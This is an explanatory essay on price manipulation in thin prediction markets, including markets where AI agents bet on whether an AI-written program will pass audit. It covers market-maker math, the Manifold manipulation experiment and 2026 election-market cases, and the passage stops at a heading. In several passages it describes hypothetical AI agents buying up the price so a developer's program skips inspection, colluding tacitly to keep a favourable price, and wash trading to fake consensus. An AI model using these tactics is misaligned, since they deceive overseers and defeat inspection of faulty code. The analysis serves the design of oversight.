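# Thin markets and price manipulation when a few automated traders set the price

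## How a price forms when few traders set it

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 70 cents, observers commonly read the price as a 70 per cent chance of the event. These markets usually cover elections, sports results and inflation figures, but they could also be used to oversee AI systems. Suppose a company wants to know whether a large program written by an AI system is sound, but nobody on its staff has time to read all of it. The company opens a market in a contract that pays one dollar if the program passes a full audit next month, and lets a handful of AI agents bet on it. The company starts using the program if the price is high, and calls the auditors in early if it is low.

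The price serves as an oversight signal, a number that an overseer watches to decide whether to inspect, restrict or stop an AI system. It is informative only if at least one agent knows something about the system and gains by betting on that knowledge. Agents with other motives must not be able to push the price away from the level that knowledge supports and keep it there. The contract must also pay out according to the facts, or agents will bet on whatever else determines the payout.

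Prediction markets with human traders have a fairly good record. The economist Hanson (2003) collected early results in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. Prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange for election contracts, were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in 6 of 8, though that is a small sample. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, cautions that much of the evidence for accuracy comes from markets that strictly limit how much any one trader may hold. A market of a few well-funded AI agents might have no such limit.

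### Contracts, order books and automated market makers

A buyer who pays 70 cents for a contract gains 30 cents if the event happens and loses the 70 cents if it does not. A trader who puts the chance at 80 per cent therefore expects to gain 10 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, and buying raises the price. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, calls these event contracts. According to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), trading on the prediction markets the agency supervises exceeded $25 billion in 2025.

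A contract's resolution is the decision, made after the event, about what it pays. Hanson's design assumes that people can later verify the outcome with little controversy, which is easier for an election than for the soundness of a program. In the audit market, traders bet on the auditors' verdict, including any mistakes the auditors are likely to make. A trader may also interfere with the outcome itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) concerns contracts on an asset's price, where a trader who holds the contract can shift the figure that determines the payout by trading the asset just before settlement.

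On most exchanges the price forms in an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. A new order trades against the best available offer, then the next best. Suppose the only offers to sell the audit contract are 50 contracts at 52 cents, 50 at 60 cents and 100 at 75 cents. A trader who wants 200 contracts buys them all for $131, and the last traded price is then 75 cents. If ten thousand contracts had been on offer at 52 cents, the whole order would have traded at that price.

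Price impact is how far the price moves when someone buys or sells a given amount. A thin market has so few traders, or so little money, that one ordinary-sized trade moves the price noticeably. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both run on order books, and that the weakness of this design is thin trading, because a newcomer often finds nobody to trade with.

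A busy exchange can contain many thin markets. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) reports 11.4 million trades on Kalshi during one week of September 2026 in parlays, which are contracts on several events at once. Those trades were spread over 5.76 million separate parlays, or about two trades for each. A contract on the soundness of one program would probably attract similarly few traders.

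An automated market maker is a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade, so traders don't need to find a partner. A sponsor covers whatever the formula loses. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and moved to an order book. Aldridge sees this as a general pattern in which the sponsor's money is well spent while trading partners are scarce, and once enough traders arrive, they can quote prices to one another. A market among five or ten AI agents has few trading partners, so an automated market maker is the natural design for it.

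### What it costs to move a price

The standard automated market maker for prediction markets is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). One share in an outcome pays one dollar if that outcome occurs. Write q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ for the number of shares that traders hold in each of n outcomes. The cost function is

C(q₁, …, qₙ) = b · log( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

where the logarithm is natural and b is a positive number that the sponsor fixes in advance. A trader pays the difference between the value of C after the trade and its value before. The price of outcome i at any moment is

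pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

and the prices of all the outcomes add up to one.

In a market with b = 100 and two outcomes, Yes and No, both share counts start at zero, the price of Yes is 0.5, and C is 100 · log 2, or about 69.3. A trader buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.9. At that price exp(q₁/100) must be nine times exp(0), so q₁ = 100 · log 9, or about 219.7 shares. C has risen to 100 · log 10, or about 230.3, and the trader has paid the difference of about 160.9 dollars. The trader makes a profit of 58.8 dollars if Yes occurs, because the shares pay 219.7 dollars, and loses the full 160.9 dollars if No occurs. When the true chance of Yes is 0.5, the trader loses about 51.1 dollars on average.

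There is a shorter way to the same figure. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) sets out the trader's profit under the LMSR as the difference between two logarithmic scores, one for the new price and one for the old. Let r be the price before the trade, p the price after it, and q, now without a subscript, the true chance of Yes. If Yes occurs the trader gains b · log(p/r), and if No occurs the trader gains b · log((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is negative for someone who bought Yes. The expected gain is therefore

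b · [ q · log(p/r) + (1 − q) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

For a given r and q, this expression is largest when p equals q, so a trader who cares only about average winnings does best to move the price exactly to its own estimate. Overshooting can still be profitable. The trader in the example paid an average of about 73 cents per share, so it makes money on average whenever the true chance is above 0.73, even if that chance is well below 0.9.

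Moshrefi and colleagues write the sponsor's loss as b times the logarithm of the closing price over the opening price, where both prices are for the outcome that occurs. A closing price cannot exceed one, so with two outcomes and an opening price of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most b · log 2, or 69.3 dollars when b is 100. With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the maximum loss is b · log n. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that the payments from the intermediate trades cancel, so the loss depends only on the first and last prices, no matter how many trades occur between them.

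The parameter b settles how thin such a market is. The figures below all start from a price of 0.5 and are in dollars.

| b | Price of Yes after a $10 purchase | Cost of pushing the price to 0.9 | Average loss from that push if the true chance is 0.5 | Average gain from it if the true chance is 0.9 | Sponsor's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 160.9 | 51.1 | 36.8 | 69.3 |
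| 1,000 | 0.505 | 1,609.4 | 510.8 | 368.1 | 693.1 |

A larger b increases the cost of producing a false price, the reward for honest work and the sponsor's bill, all in the same proportion. The reward matters as much as the deterrent. If an agent has to spend 20 dollars of computing time to read the program, a market with b = 10 gives it no reason to, since even finding that the program is very probably sound would earn it only 3.7 dollars on average. The price would then stay near its starting point because no one had read the program.

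### Manipulation, wash trading and tacit collusion

Price manipulation means acting to move a price away from what the traders' information supports, for gain inside or outside the market. The definition in the CFTC's *Futures Glossary* covers any planned practice that "causes or maintains an artificial price", so holding a price still when it ought to fall is also manipulation.

In the audit market, a manipulating agent's gain would come mostly from outside the market. Suppose the company skips the early inspection whenever the price is above 0.8, and suppose the true chance that the program passes is 0.5. With b = 100, an agent that buys until the price just reaches 0.8 spends 91.6 dollars and loses 22.3 of them on average. If the agent acts for a developer to whom an uninspected release is worth thousands of dollars, that loss is minor. The sponsor would have to set b in proportion to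 the stakes outside the market, which for the release of an AI system can be far larger than any subsidy a sponsor is likely to offer.

Wash trading is trading with oneself or with partners to create volume without changing anyone's real position. US law prohibits it on futures exchanges, according to the CFTC. It can mislead an overseer who takes heavy trading as a sign that many traders agree with the price. Under the LMSR, an agent that buys 200 shares and sells them back recovers exactly what it paid, as long as nobody trades in between and the operator charges no fee. The agent can then create volume for free, so volume doesn't indicate how many agents have examined the program.

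Traders may also distort a price through tacit collusion, in which they hold back from competing with one another without any agreement or message. They can do this without making a false statement or a forbidden trade. Two agents in an order-book market might both know that the program is faulty. Racing each other to sell would quickly bring the price down to the right level, but if each sells only a little at a time, the price stays high for the next sale and both earn more. Meanwhile, the overseer keeps seeing a price that is too favourable.

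### Why informed traders may not trade at all

The usual defence of prediction markets assumes that traders who know a price is wrong will trade to profit from it. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, published in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), gives a reason to doubt that they will. The theorem concerns rational traders whose only reason to trade is private information.

The theorem assumes that before any private information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, such as exchanges that insure them against risk. It also assumes that none of them enjoys risk for its own sake, and that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and how likely it would be if it were not. Traders with a common prior, meaning identical starting probabilities for everything, always agree in this way,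 but the proof doesn't require a common prior. Finally, everyone's acceptance of the proposed trade must be common knowledge, meaning that each trader knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on without end. Under these assumptions, private information cannot produce a trade that anyone strictly prefers to no trade, and traders who dislike risk do not trade at all.

The intuition is that a willing partner is bad news. Milgrom and Stokey work this through with two traders, here A and B, and a clue that can take five values. These are the joint probabilities:

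| Clue | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A learns only which of these groups contains the clue: 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 alone. B learns only which of a different set of groups contains it: 1 alone, 2 or 3, or 4 or 5. Under the proposed bet, B pays A one dollar if the event happens, and A pays B one dollar if it does not. The clue is 3. A knows it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of the event at two thirds, while B knows it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance at one third, so both like the bet.

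Each trader can also learn from the other's willingness to bet. If the clue were 1, B would know it and refuse, since the event would then have an 80 per cent chance. So when A knows only that the clue is 1 or 2, B's acceptance would show that it is 2. A's chance of winning would then be only a quarter, so A should refuse. By the same argument, B should refuse when B knows only that the clue is 4 or 5. B would therefore refuse if the clue were 4, so A, who knows the clue is 3 or 4, can conclude from B's acceptance that it is 3. The bet that seemed to favour A two to one then offers only equal chances, and a trader who is at all risk-averse would decline it.

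Milgrom and Stokey also proved that prices can change without any trade. When markets reopen after the information arrives, there is an equilibrium in which the change in prices alone reveals everything the traders jointly know. The result shows that this equilibrium exists but does not explain how prices reach it. In an order book, somebody must post or accept an offer before the price moves.

People do trade on opinions, and in large amounts. Hanson attributes this to widespread irrationality, or to people betting to show off their expertise, and he doubts that a sponsor could attract much more of this trading to a new market. Present AI agents may not reason far enough for the theorem to apply to them either. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had language models trade on private signals and found that the market price became less accurate when traders had to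 reason through more than two levels of what others know. This limitation is of little help to an overseer, because an agent that cannot work out what another's trade implies is also slow to bring that information into the price.

A market that cannot count on muddled opinion needs another source of profit for informed traders. One source is noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the outcome and whose losses pay the informed traders, as in the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. A private market among AI agents would have no noise traders unless the overseer added them. The other source is a subsidy, which the LMSR provides. Hanson's traders expect to profit from correcting the price and need nobody to take the opposite side, because the sponsor pays. The subsidy also works in a case that he considers hopeless for an ordinary market, in which only one trader has some information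 and the others know they lack it, so nobody will bet against that trader. An AI agent is in that position if it has read the program and the other agents have not.

### Who corrects a wrong price

In the earlier example, the manipulator pushed the price of Yes from 0.5 to 0.9. A second agent that knows the true chance is 0.5 can buy No shares until the price of Yes returns to 0.5. It pays 58.8 dollars for the shares and expects to gain 51.1 dollars, exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. This transfer is the basis of an argument that manipulators can make prices more accurate by subsidising informed traders.

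How far the second agent can correct the price depends on its money as well as its knowledge. With 20 dollars, it can bring the price down only to about 0.74, and the manipulator may buy again the next day. In a thin market's order book, there may be no one on the other side at all. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines a market where one large, biased trader faces others who base their views partly on the market price. These traders treat the false price as evidence, so they disagree with it less and have less reason to bet against it.

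The number of traders is a poor guide to how accurate a price is. Galanis cites a 2024 study by Bossaerts and colleagues of prediction markets that ran on the LMSR with real participants. Informed traders were a small minority, but markets with some of them forecast better than markets with none. Even informed traders can leave a price stuck if what each one knows is useful only in combination with what the others know. For example, two agents might each see one half of a program, where each half uses format X or format Y with equal probability and the program works only if the formats match. Together they know whether it works, but each agent still puts the chance of a match at one half whichever format it sees, so neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5.

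Similarity among traders does more damage, because it removes the disagreement that correction needs. Suppose each of ten agents has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a fault. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million, so at least one will almost always see the fault and bet against the program. If the ten are copies of one model that go wrong together, that chance is 30 per cent, the same as for one agent. Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran LMSR markets with b = 100 and two outcomes, the same settings as in the worked example. They estimated that ten copies of one language model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

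Agreement is harmless, and can be useful, when the shared information is right. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price tracked the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. But when every agent has overlooked the same fault in a program and puts its chance of passing at 0.9, the price settles at 0.9, and no agent sees a profit in moving it. Giving the agents more money would not correct the price. An overseer who watches only the price could not distinguish this market from one in which ten independent readers had each examined the program and found it sound.

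## Random price shocks in 817 Manifold markets

Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports the largest experiment to distort prices deliberately and track whether traders correct them. The two economists placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users write questions and bet on the answers, and followed the prices for up to 60 days. More than half of the average price shock remained at the end. Earlier studies had mostly found that prices recovered within minutes, hours or days, and there is also a theoretical argument that manipulators make prices more accurate.

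### The experiment

Manifold runs on an automated market maker called Maniswap. It holds a reserve of y Yes shares and n No shares, and trades so as to keep the quantity

y^p · n^(1 − p)

constant, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that lets a market open at a price other than 50 per cent. In a market that opens at 50 per cent, p is one half, the rule amounts to keeping the product y · n constant, and the price of Yes is n / (n + y). When a trader spends x on Yes shares, the market maker turns the money into x Yes shares and x No shares, adds them to its reserve, and hands over enough Yes shares to bring the product back to its old value. The reserve then holds more No shares and fewer Yes shares, so the price of Yes is higher.

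With 1,000 shares of each kind in reserve, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.55 costs 105.5 units of currency and buys 201 shares. The same move costs 105.4 under the LMSR with b = 1,000.

Traders in the main experiment used Mana, a currency they could buy at 100 Mana to the dollar but could not change back. They could give their winnings to charity at the same rate, and Manifold ranked them by monthly earnings. Prices on the site were well calibrated. For example, events priced near 40 per cent had happened about 40 per cent of the time. Programs that search for mispriced contracts did much of the trading, so these markets already had automated traders correcting prices.

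Rasooly and Rozzi chose yes-or-no questions with at least ten traders and at least 30 days left to run. They left out any market where moving the price by 5 percentage points would cost more than 200 Mana, so no single bet cost more than two dollars. Artificial intelligence was the most common topic, with 103 questions.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, the economists randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought Yes shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 points, bought No shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and placed no bets in the third. Of the 817 markets in the final sample, 556 received a bet. The economists recorded prices every hour from the day before the bet until 30 days after it, for about 600,000 observations, and once more at 60 days. News also moves prices, but it should affect the Yes and No groups alike, so the average gap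 between their prices measures the effect of the bets.

### What remained of the shocks

The gap began at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 8 points. The estimate was slightly larger, at 5.9 points, in the 771 markets that had not yet resolved.

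Prices corrected far less than Rasooly and Rozzi had expected. In their preregistered analysis plan, they guessed that about 3 of the 10 points would remain after one week. The 60-day result, however, depends on comparing the two treated groups with each other. In the full sample, markets that the bets had pushed down were only 1.2 points below the untouched ones after 60 days, a difference well within the margin of error.

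Some markets recovered better than others. The table gives the gap after one week, in percentage points. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the trait had no effect.

| Trait of the market | Gap where the trait is present or high | Gap where it is absent or low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Volume in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
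| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

Metaculus is a forecasting site that publishes its own probabilities, so traders on those questions could check the market price against them. All five differences go in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the one for recent volume is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the evidence on total volume is weak. Nobody assigned these traits at random, so they may reflect something else, such as how interesting the question is. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, only 37 per cent of the shock had reversed after a week, compared with 25 per cent across all markets.

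The row on recent volume is the most informative. Most markets had no trading in the 24 hours before the bet, so this row in effect compares markets with some recent trading to markets with none. Only 104 of the treated markets had any, and in those about half of the shock disappeared within a week. In many of the others, the price probably stayed where the bet had left it because nobody looked at the market, and an automated market maker changes its price only when someone trades.

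### Why traders leave part of a shock standing

Inattention is only part of the explanation. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, part of the shock survives even though every trader pays attention. Each trader has a personal estimate of the event's probability, has limited money and dislikes risk. Traders whose estimates are above the price hold Yes shares, and those whose estimates are below it hold No shares. If an outsider pushes the price up, holders of Yes shares sell some, holders of No shares buy more, and anyone whose estimate lies between the old and new prices switches from Yes to No. These trades push the price back down.

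Traders stop before they fully reverse the price rise because each extra share adds risk. The basic simulation has 11 traders with 100 units of money each and estimates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The market maker starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, so an outsider spends 105.5 units to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.55, more than any one trader has. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the traders reverse only about 40 per cent of the rise, and the price settles near 0.53. With 61 traders, they reverse 82 per cent.

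Learning from the price makes the correction weaker still. Suppose a trader with estimate π sees the price p and revises the estimate to

π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. It follows that

p − π′ = (1 − λ)(p − π)

so learning shrinks the trader's disagreement with the price by the factor 1 − λ. If a trader's own estimate is 0.40, the false price is 0.55 and λ is 0.6, the revised estimate is 0.49. The trader now thinks the price is 6 points too high instead of 15, and bets less against it. In the simulations, the share of the shock that traders eventually undo falls from 40 per cent when λ is 0 to 26 per cent at 0.6 and 16 per cent at 0.8. When λ is 1 the traders have no opinion apart from the price, and they undo nothing.

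Learning from the price is reasonable, since a purchase often comes from someone who knows something, but a manipulator can profit from it. In the simulated market of *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the large trader's distortion lasted longer when the other bettors followed the herd. The Metaculus result is also consistent with this, because a trader with an outside estimate has less need to learn from the price.

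### A second experiment with dollars

In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi used these markets to test whether real money would make traders correct prices faster. They registered a plan for 110 of them and placed their bets between December 2024 and February 2025. There were too few markets for a control group, so they bet either Yes or No in each one. They reduced the shock from 5 points to 4 because their first results had already circulated and a run of identical 5-point moves might have looked suspicious. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175.

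The gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. Manifold closed the sweepcash markets on the day the data collection was due to end, so only 89 of them have data for a seventh day, when their gap was 3.5 points. Real money at this scale made no clear difference. Sweepcash prices recovered somewhat faster than those in the main experiment, but the margins of error are wide and the sweepcash markets were also busier. Among Mana markets with recent trading, traders undid 51 per cent of the shock, against 43 per cent in comparable sweepcash markets.

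### The argument that manipulators improve prices

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that the prospect of manipulation can make prices more accurate on average. They start from Kyle's model. In its basic version, a market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the asset's expected value given that total. One trader knows the true value, and the noise traders' orders mask that trader's own. If the noise traders' combined orders have a standard deviation of σ shares, and the value has a standard deviation of s dollars per share, the informed trader expects to earn σs/2.

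Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants to make money but also has a target price, and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target. The other traders know the target's average value but not its exact value.

1. The market expects a certain amount of buying from the manipulator and discounts it. The average target therefore has no effect on the price.
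2. The rest of the manipulator's trading is unpredictable and carries no information about the asset, so it works like additional noise trading.
3. More noise means more profit for anyone who is informed, because an informed trader can place larger orders without giving the information away.
4. Higher profits lead more traders to pay for information, or lead the same traders to pay for more of it. Their trades bring the price closer to the true value on average.

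To illustrate the subsidy, suppose that in the market on the soundness of a program, s is 0.2 dollars and noise trading has a standard deviation of 100 contracts. An informed agent then expects to earn 10 dollars, less than the 20 dollars it costs to read the program. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders add an independent standard deviation of 300 contracts, the total standard deviation rises to about 316 and the expected profit to about 31.6 dollars, so reading the program becomes profitable. The price becomes more accurate only because the agent now reads the program. In Kyle's basic model, extra noise alone does not change how informative the price is, because the informed trader trades more in response.

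The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* makes the case in reply to the writer Matt Yglesias, who had objected that energy companies could easily afford to lose money distorting a market on climate change. The post grants that a purchase raises the price if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. Its claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know, so it offers little reassurance to an overseer who faces one particular manipulated price.

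The argument depends on these assumptions:

- Traders know that a manipulator may be present and are right about the average target. If they expect nobody to be pushing the price up and somebody is, they will mistake the buying for information.
- The manipulator's orders are unrelated to the true value. A developer who buys most heavily when its program is faulty breaks this assumption, because heavy buying then goes with bad programs.
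- Traders care only about average winnings, which Hanson and Oprea's 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, states explicitly, and they have enough money to act on what they know.
- Effort produces information. If no agent can find the fault at any reasonable cost, larger profits will not reveal it.
- Whoever sets the price draws conclusions from the orders. Maniswap and the LMSR draw none, so later traders have to do all of the discounting.

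Hanson and Oprea wrote in their draft that manipulators increase accuracy, but in the published title they wrote only that a manipulator "can" help. The weaker wording fits the model better.

### Racetracks, laboratories and elections

Before the Manifold experiment, most of the evidence seemed to support Hanson. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses and cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly moved the odds, because racetrack odds depend on each horse's share of the money bet. Camerer compared each horse with another in the same race that had similar odds. The temporary bets tended slightly to attract other money, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. His explanation is that some bettors read information into the bets while others did not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out.

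Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so they could identify the value only by combining their information. Without manipulators, prices indicated the right amount fairly well. In further sessions, some traders received extra pay for pushing the price up, but prices were no less accurate. The other traders compensated for the inflated offers by changing the prices at which they would trade. A companion experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, added outsiders who forecast the asset's value from the price alone, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. Those traders tried to mislead the outsiders, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

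Election markets offer the nearest comparison to Manifold. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign, choosing the side by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2 per cent of all trading in those markets. On average they raised the price of the contract by 4 per cent within half an hour. Half of that increase had gone after two hours and all of it within twelve. The trades in the second half of the campaign raised prices by 8 per cent. An increase of about 4 per cent remained after five hours, and the effect took a full day to disappear.

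Rhode and Strumpf also studied an apparent attack on TradeSports, an online exchange. On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales drove the contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 points in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. An attack the month before moved the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes.

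Rhode and Strumpf's oldest evidence comes from election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, where party officials bet openly. Newspapers reported 46 accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing. In cases where Democrats were accused of manipulating a presidential market, the Democrat's price jumped by about 12 points over two days and then fell back sharply. But when Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, prices stayed above their earlier range for at least five days. This evidence is the weakest of the three, because an accusation doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the price, and real news may have caused some of the jumps.

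### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because the experimenters measured different things. Camerer withdrew his bets after about twelve minutes, so the odds could stay distorted only if other bettors had followed him. Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place, so the price could recover only if other traders bet against them. If everyone had ignored the bets, Camerer would have found no lasting effect, while Rasooly and Rozzi would have found that the whole shock lasted.

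Rhode and Strumpf's eleven trades were also too few to detect a small, lasting effect, because ordinary price movements soon hide it. With 556 treated markets, Rasooly and Rozzi could detect a gap that Rhode and Strumpf could not have distinguished from zero.

The remaining differences concern the traders who might correct the price. In the laboratory, traders faced a bias that always ran upwards and could allow for it. On TradeSports, a 44-point fall without news was an obvious mistake. On Manifold, a 5-point move looked like an ordinary change of opinion, and traders did not know that an experiment was under way. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their shocks lasted partly because they were modest, since traders are less likely to believe a very large one.

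Traders in presidential markets could also judge the candidates' chances from polls or campaign news without relying on the price, and the laboratory traders each had a private clue. But on an obscure Manifold question, the price may have been the only estimate available.

Finally, traders will correct a price only if doing so is worth their time. In the Manifold market with 1,000 shares of each kind, suppose a trader is certain that the right price is 0.50 and finds it at 0.55. Buying No shares until the price is right costs 95.5 Mana and yields an average profit of 5 Mana, or five cents for charity, which might not arrive for a year or more. On TradeSports, the October attacker had put in about $20,000 and would have lost over $2,000 by buying back at once. Other traders could make that amount within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf note that all of their markets were large, with few possible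 outcomes and a diversity of opinion among traders. A market on one program among a few similar AI agents would share only the small number of outcomes.

### What small random bets show about a determined manipulator

Play money is a weaker objection to the Manifold results than it may seem, because users did care what their winnings were worth. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the charitable value of Mana by 90%, donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. The sweepcash results were also similar. The small stakes remain a limitation. Even a typical sweepcash bet, on a contract priced near 50 cents, left a trader only about 60 cents to gain by correcting the price. Neither experiment shows how traders with ample funds would respond if thousands of dollars were at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a shock of the same size might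 last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would take more money and traders might infer more from such an expensive bet.

The bets were also random, single and without a motive, so their effect could be measured cleanly, but they left out most of what a manipulator does. A manipulator could bet again whenever the price began to recover, pick markets that nobody was watching, or post misleading comments. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore think that their results understate the danger. However, repeated bets in one direction would give other traders a pattern to notice, and traders who knew the aim could discount the bets, as the laboratory traders did. Even then, a manipulator can gain from publicity. The attack on TradeSports failed to hold the price down, but it got national press coverage for far less than the $200,000 cost of a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*.

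The experiment also does not refute Hanson and Oprea. Their argument requires traders to expect manipulation and gather more information because of it, but Manifold's users had no warning. Rasooly and Rozzi measured how long the prices stayed displaced, not whether the threat of manipulation would have made them more accurate. Warnings also have a drawback. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that suspicion of manipulation alone led managers to make too little use of sound prices.

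The shocks did little damage to accuracy as usually measured, by average squared error. Moving a well-calibrated price by 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to this error, compared with a total of 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. The harm is greater for an overseer who acts at a fixed threshold, such as the company that skips the early inspection when the price is above 0.80. Suppose one purchase raises the price from 0.77 to 0.82. If the price then recovers at the average pace of the Manifold markets, it will still be just above 0.80 when the full audit is due 30 days later, and the company will have skipped the early inspection.

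## Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026: one buyer, a false poll and a short settlement window

Rasooly and Rozzi's bets were small, random and mostly in play money, whereas traders on the real-money exchanges have more to spend and sometimes a reason to mislead. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. CNN and Fox News quote Kalshi's probabilities in their election coverage, according to KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?* (2026). A trader who moves a price may therefore also change what viewers hear about a candidate.

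### Buying the price up

Matt Mahan, the Democratic mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California in January 2026. A Polymarket account named Fine-Tributary then spent more than $44,000 on contracts that would pay out if he won. The price rose to 96 cents, while he had about 4 per cent support in polls, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). Other traders bet against Mahan and the price gradually fell. The spike still led the *New York Post* and the *California Post* to report a surge of support for him, and influencers repeated the figure without asking who had bought the contracts.

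If the price in the main market on the governor's race reached 96 cents at all, it cannot have stayed there for long. San José Spotlight (2026) puts Mahan's peak at 36 cents on Polymarket, on the day he declared, and at 33 cents on Kalshi a day later. Fine-Tributary may have bought a smaller side contract, or the main price may have touched 96 cents too briefly to show on an ordinary chart.

One large order can move the price sharply on an order book, even in a famous market. On 25 October 2024, a Polymarket user bought $3 million of contracts on Donald Trump winning the presidential election. DL News reports that most orders on the exchange at the time were for less than $500, and that there were so few offers to sell that the price briefly hit 99 cents. That price reflected only what the last seller had asked.

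A poll measures a candidate's present support, while a contract's price reflects the chance of winning, so Mahan's 4 per cent in the polls is not a fair standard for the price either. In mid-March, Kalshi traders gave him a 13 per cent chance while an Emerson College poll had him at 3.2 per cent. A Kalshi spokesman told San José Spotlight that the buyers probably expected his support to grow, which is a reasonable defence of a 13 per cent price but not of a 96 per cent one.

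A thin market can mislead a large audience even if no one manipulates it. In a CNN segment on who would be the next Speaker of the House, the presenter Harry Enten cited a Kalshi market with only $16,000 in total trading. Bangkokbiznews reports that the order book of a similar-sized market suggested a few hundred dollars could move the price by 10 percentage points. An LMSR market with b = 1,350 would be about as easy to move, since raising its price from 0.50 to 0.60 costs b · log 1.25, or about $300. Its sponsor could lose at most $936. An overseer could therefore sponsor a market about as hard to move as the one on CNN for less than $1,000, but such a market would still be easy to manipulate.

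Most contracts on the 2026 congressional races were thin too. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research and advocacy group, examined 7,466 markets on House and Senate races. Traders had bet $133 million by 10 August, compared with $92.4 million in the whole 2024 cycle. But Senate races in Texas, Maine and Michigan and one House race in Kentucky each drew several times more than any other race, and 87 per cent of the markets drew less than $10,000 each.

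According to Fortune (2026), a wealthy partisan willing to lose money could bid up a candidate's odds, which the candidate could then cite like a poll to raise funds or win endorsements. The false odds might also keep the other side's voters at home. Fine-Tributary's trades alone do not show whether the buyer had such a plan, but the buyer could lose no more than the stake of about $44,000.

In the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a trader put more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, a reality television star. This moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Kalshi's own study, cited in Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026). On Manifold, by contrast, more than half of the average shock remained after 60 days. The difference suggests that a busy market with ample offers can absorb a very large order. However,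 a quick return to the earlier price does not prove that the earlier price was right. Pratt's odds had been high before the vote, and he finished third. Some of his supporters then cited the odds as evidence that somebody had rigged the election.

### A false poll in Los Angeles

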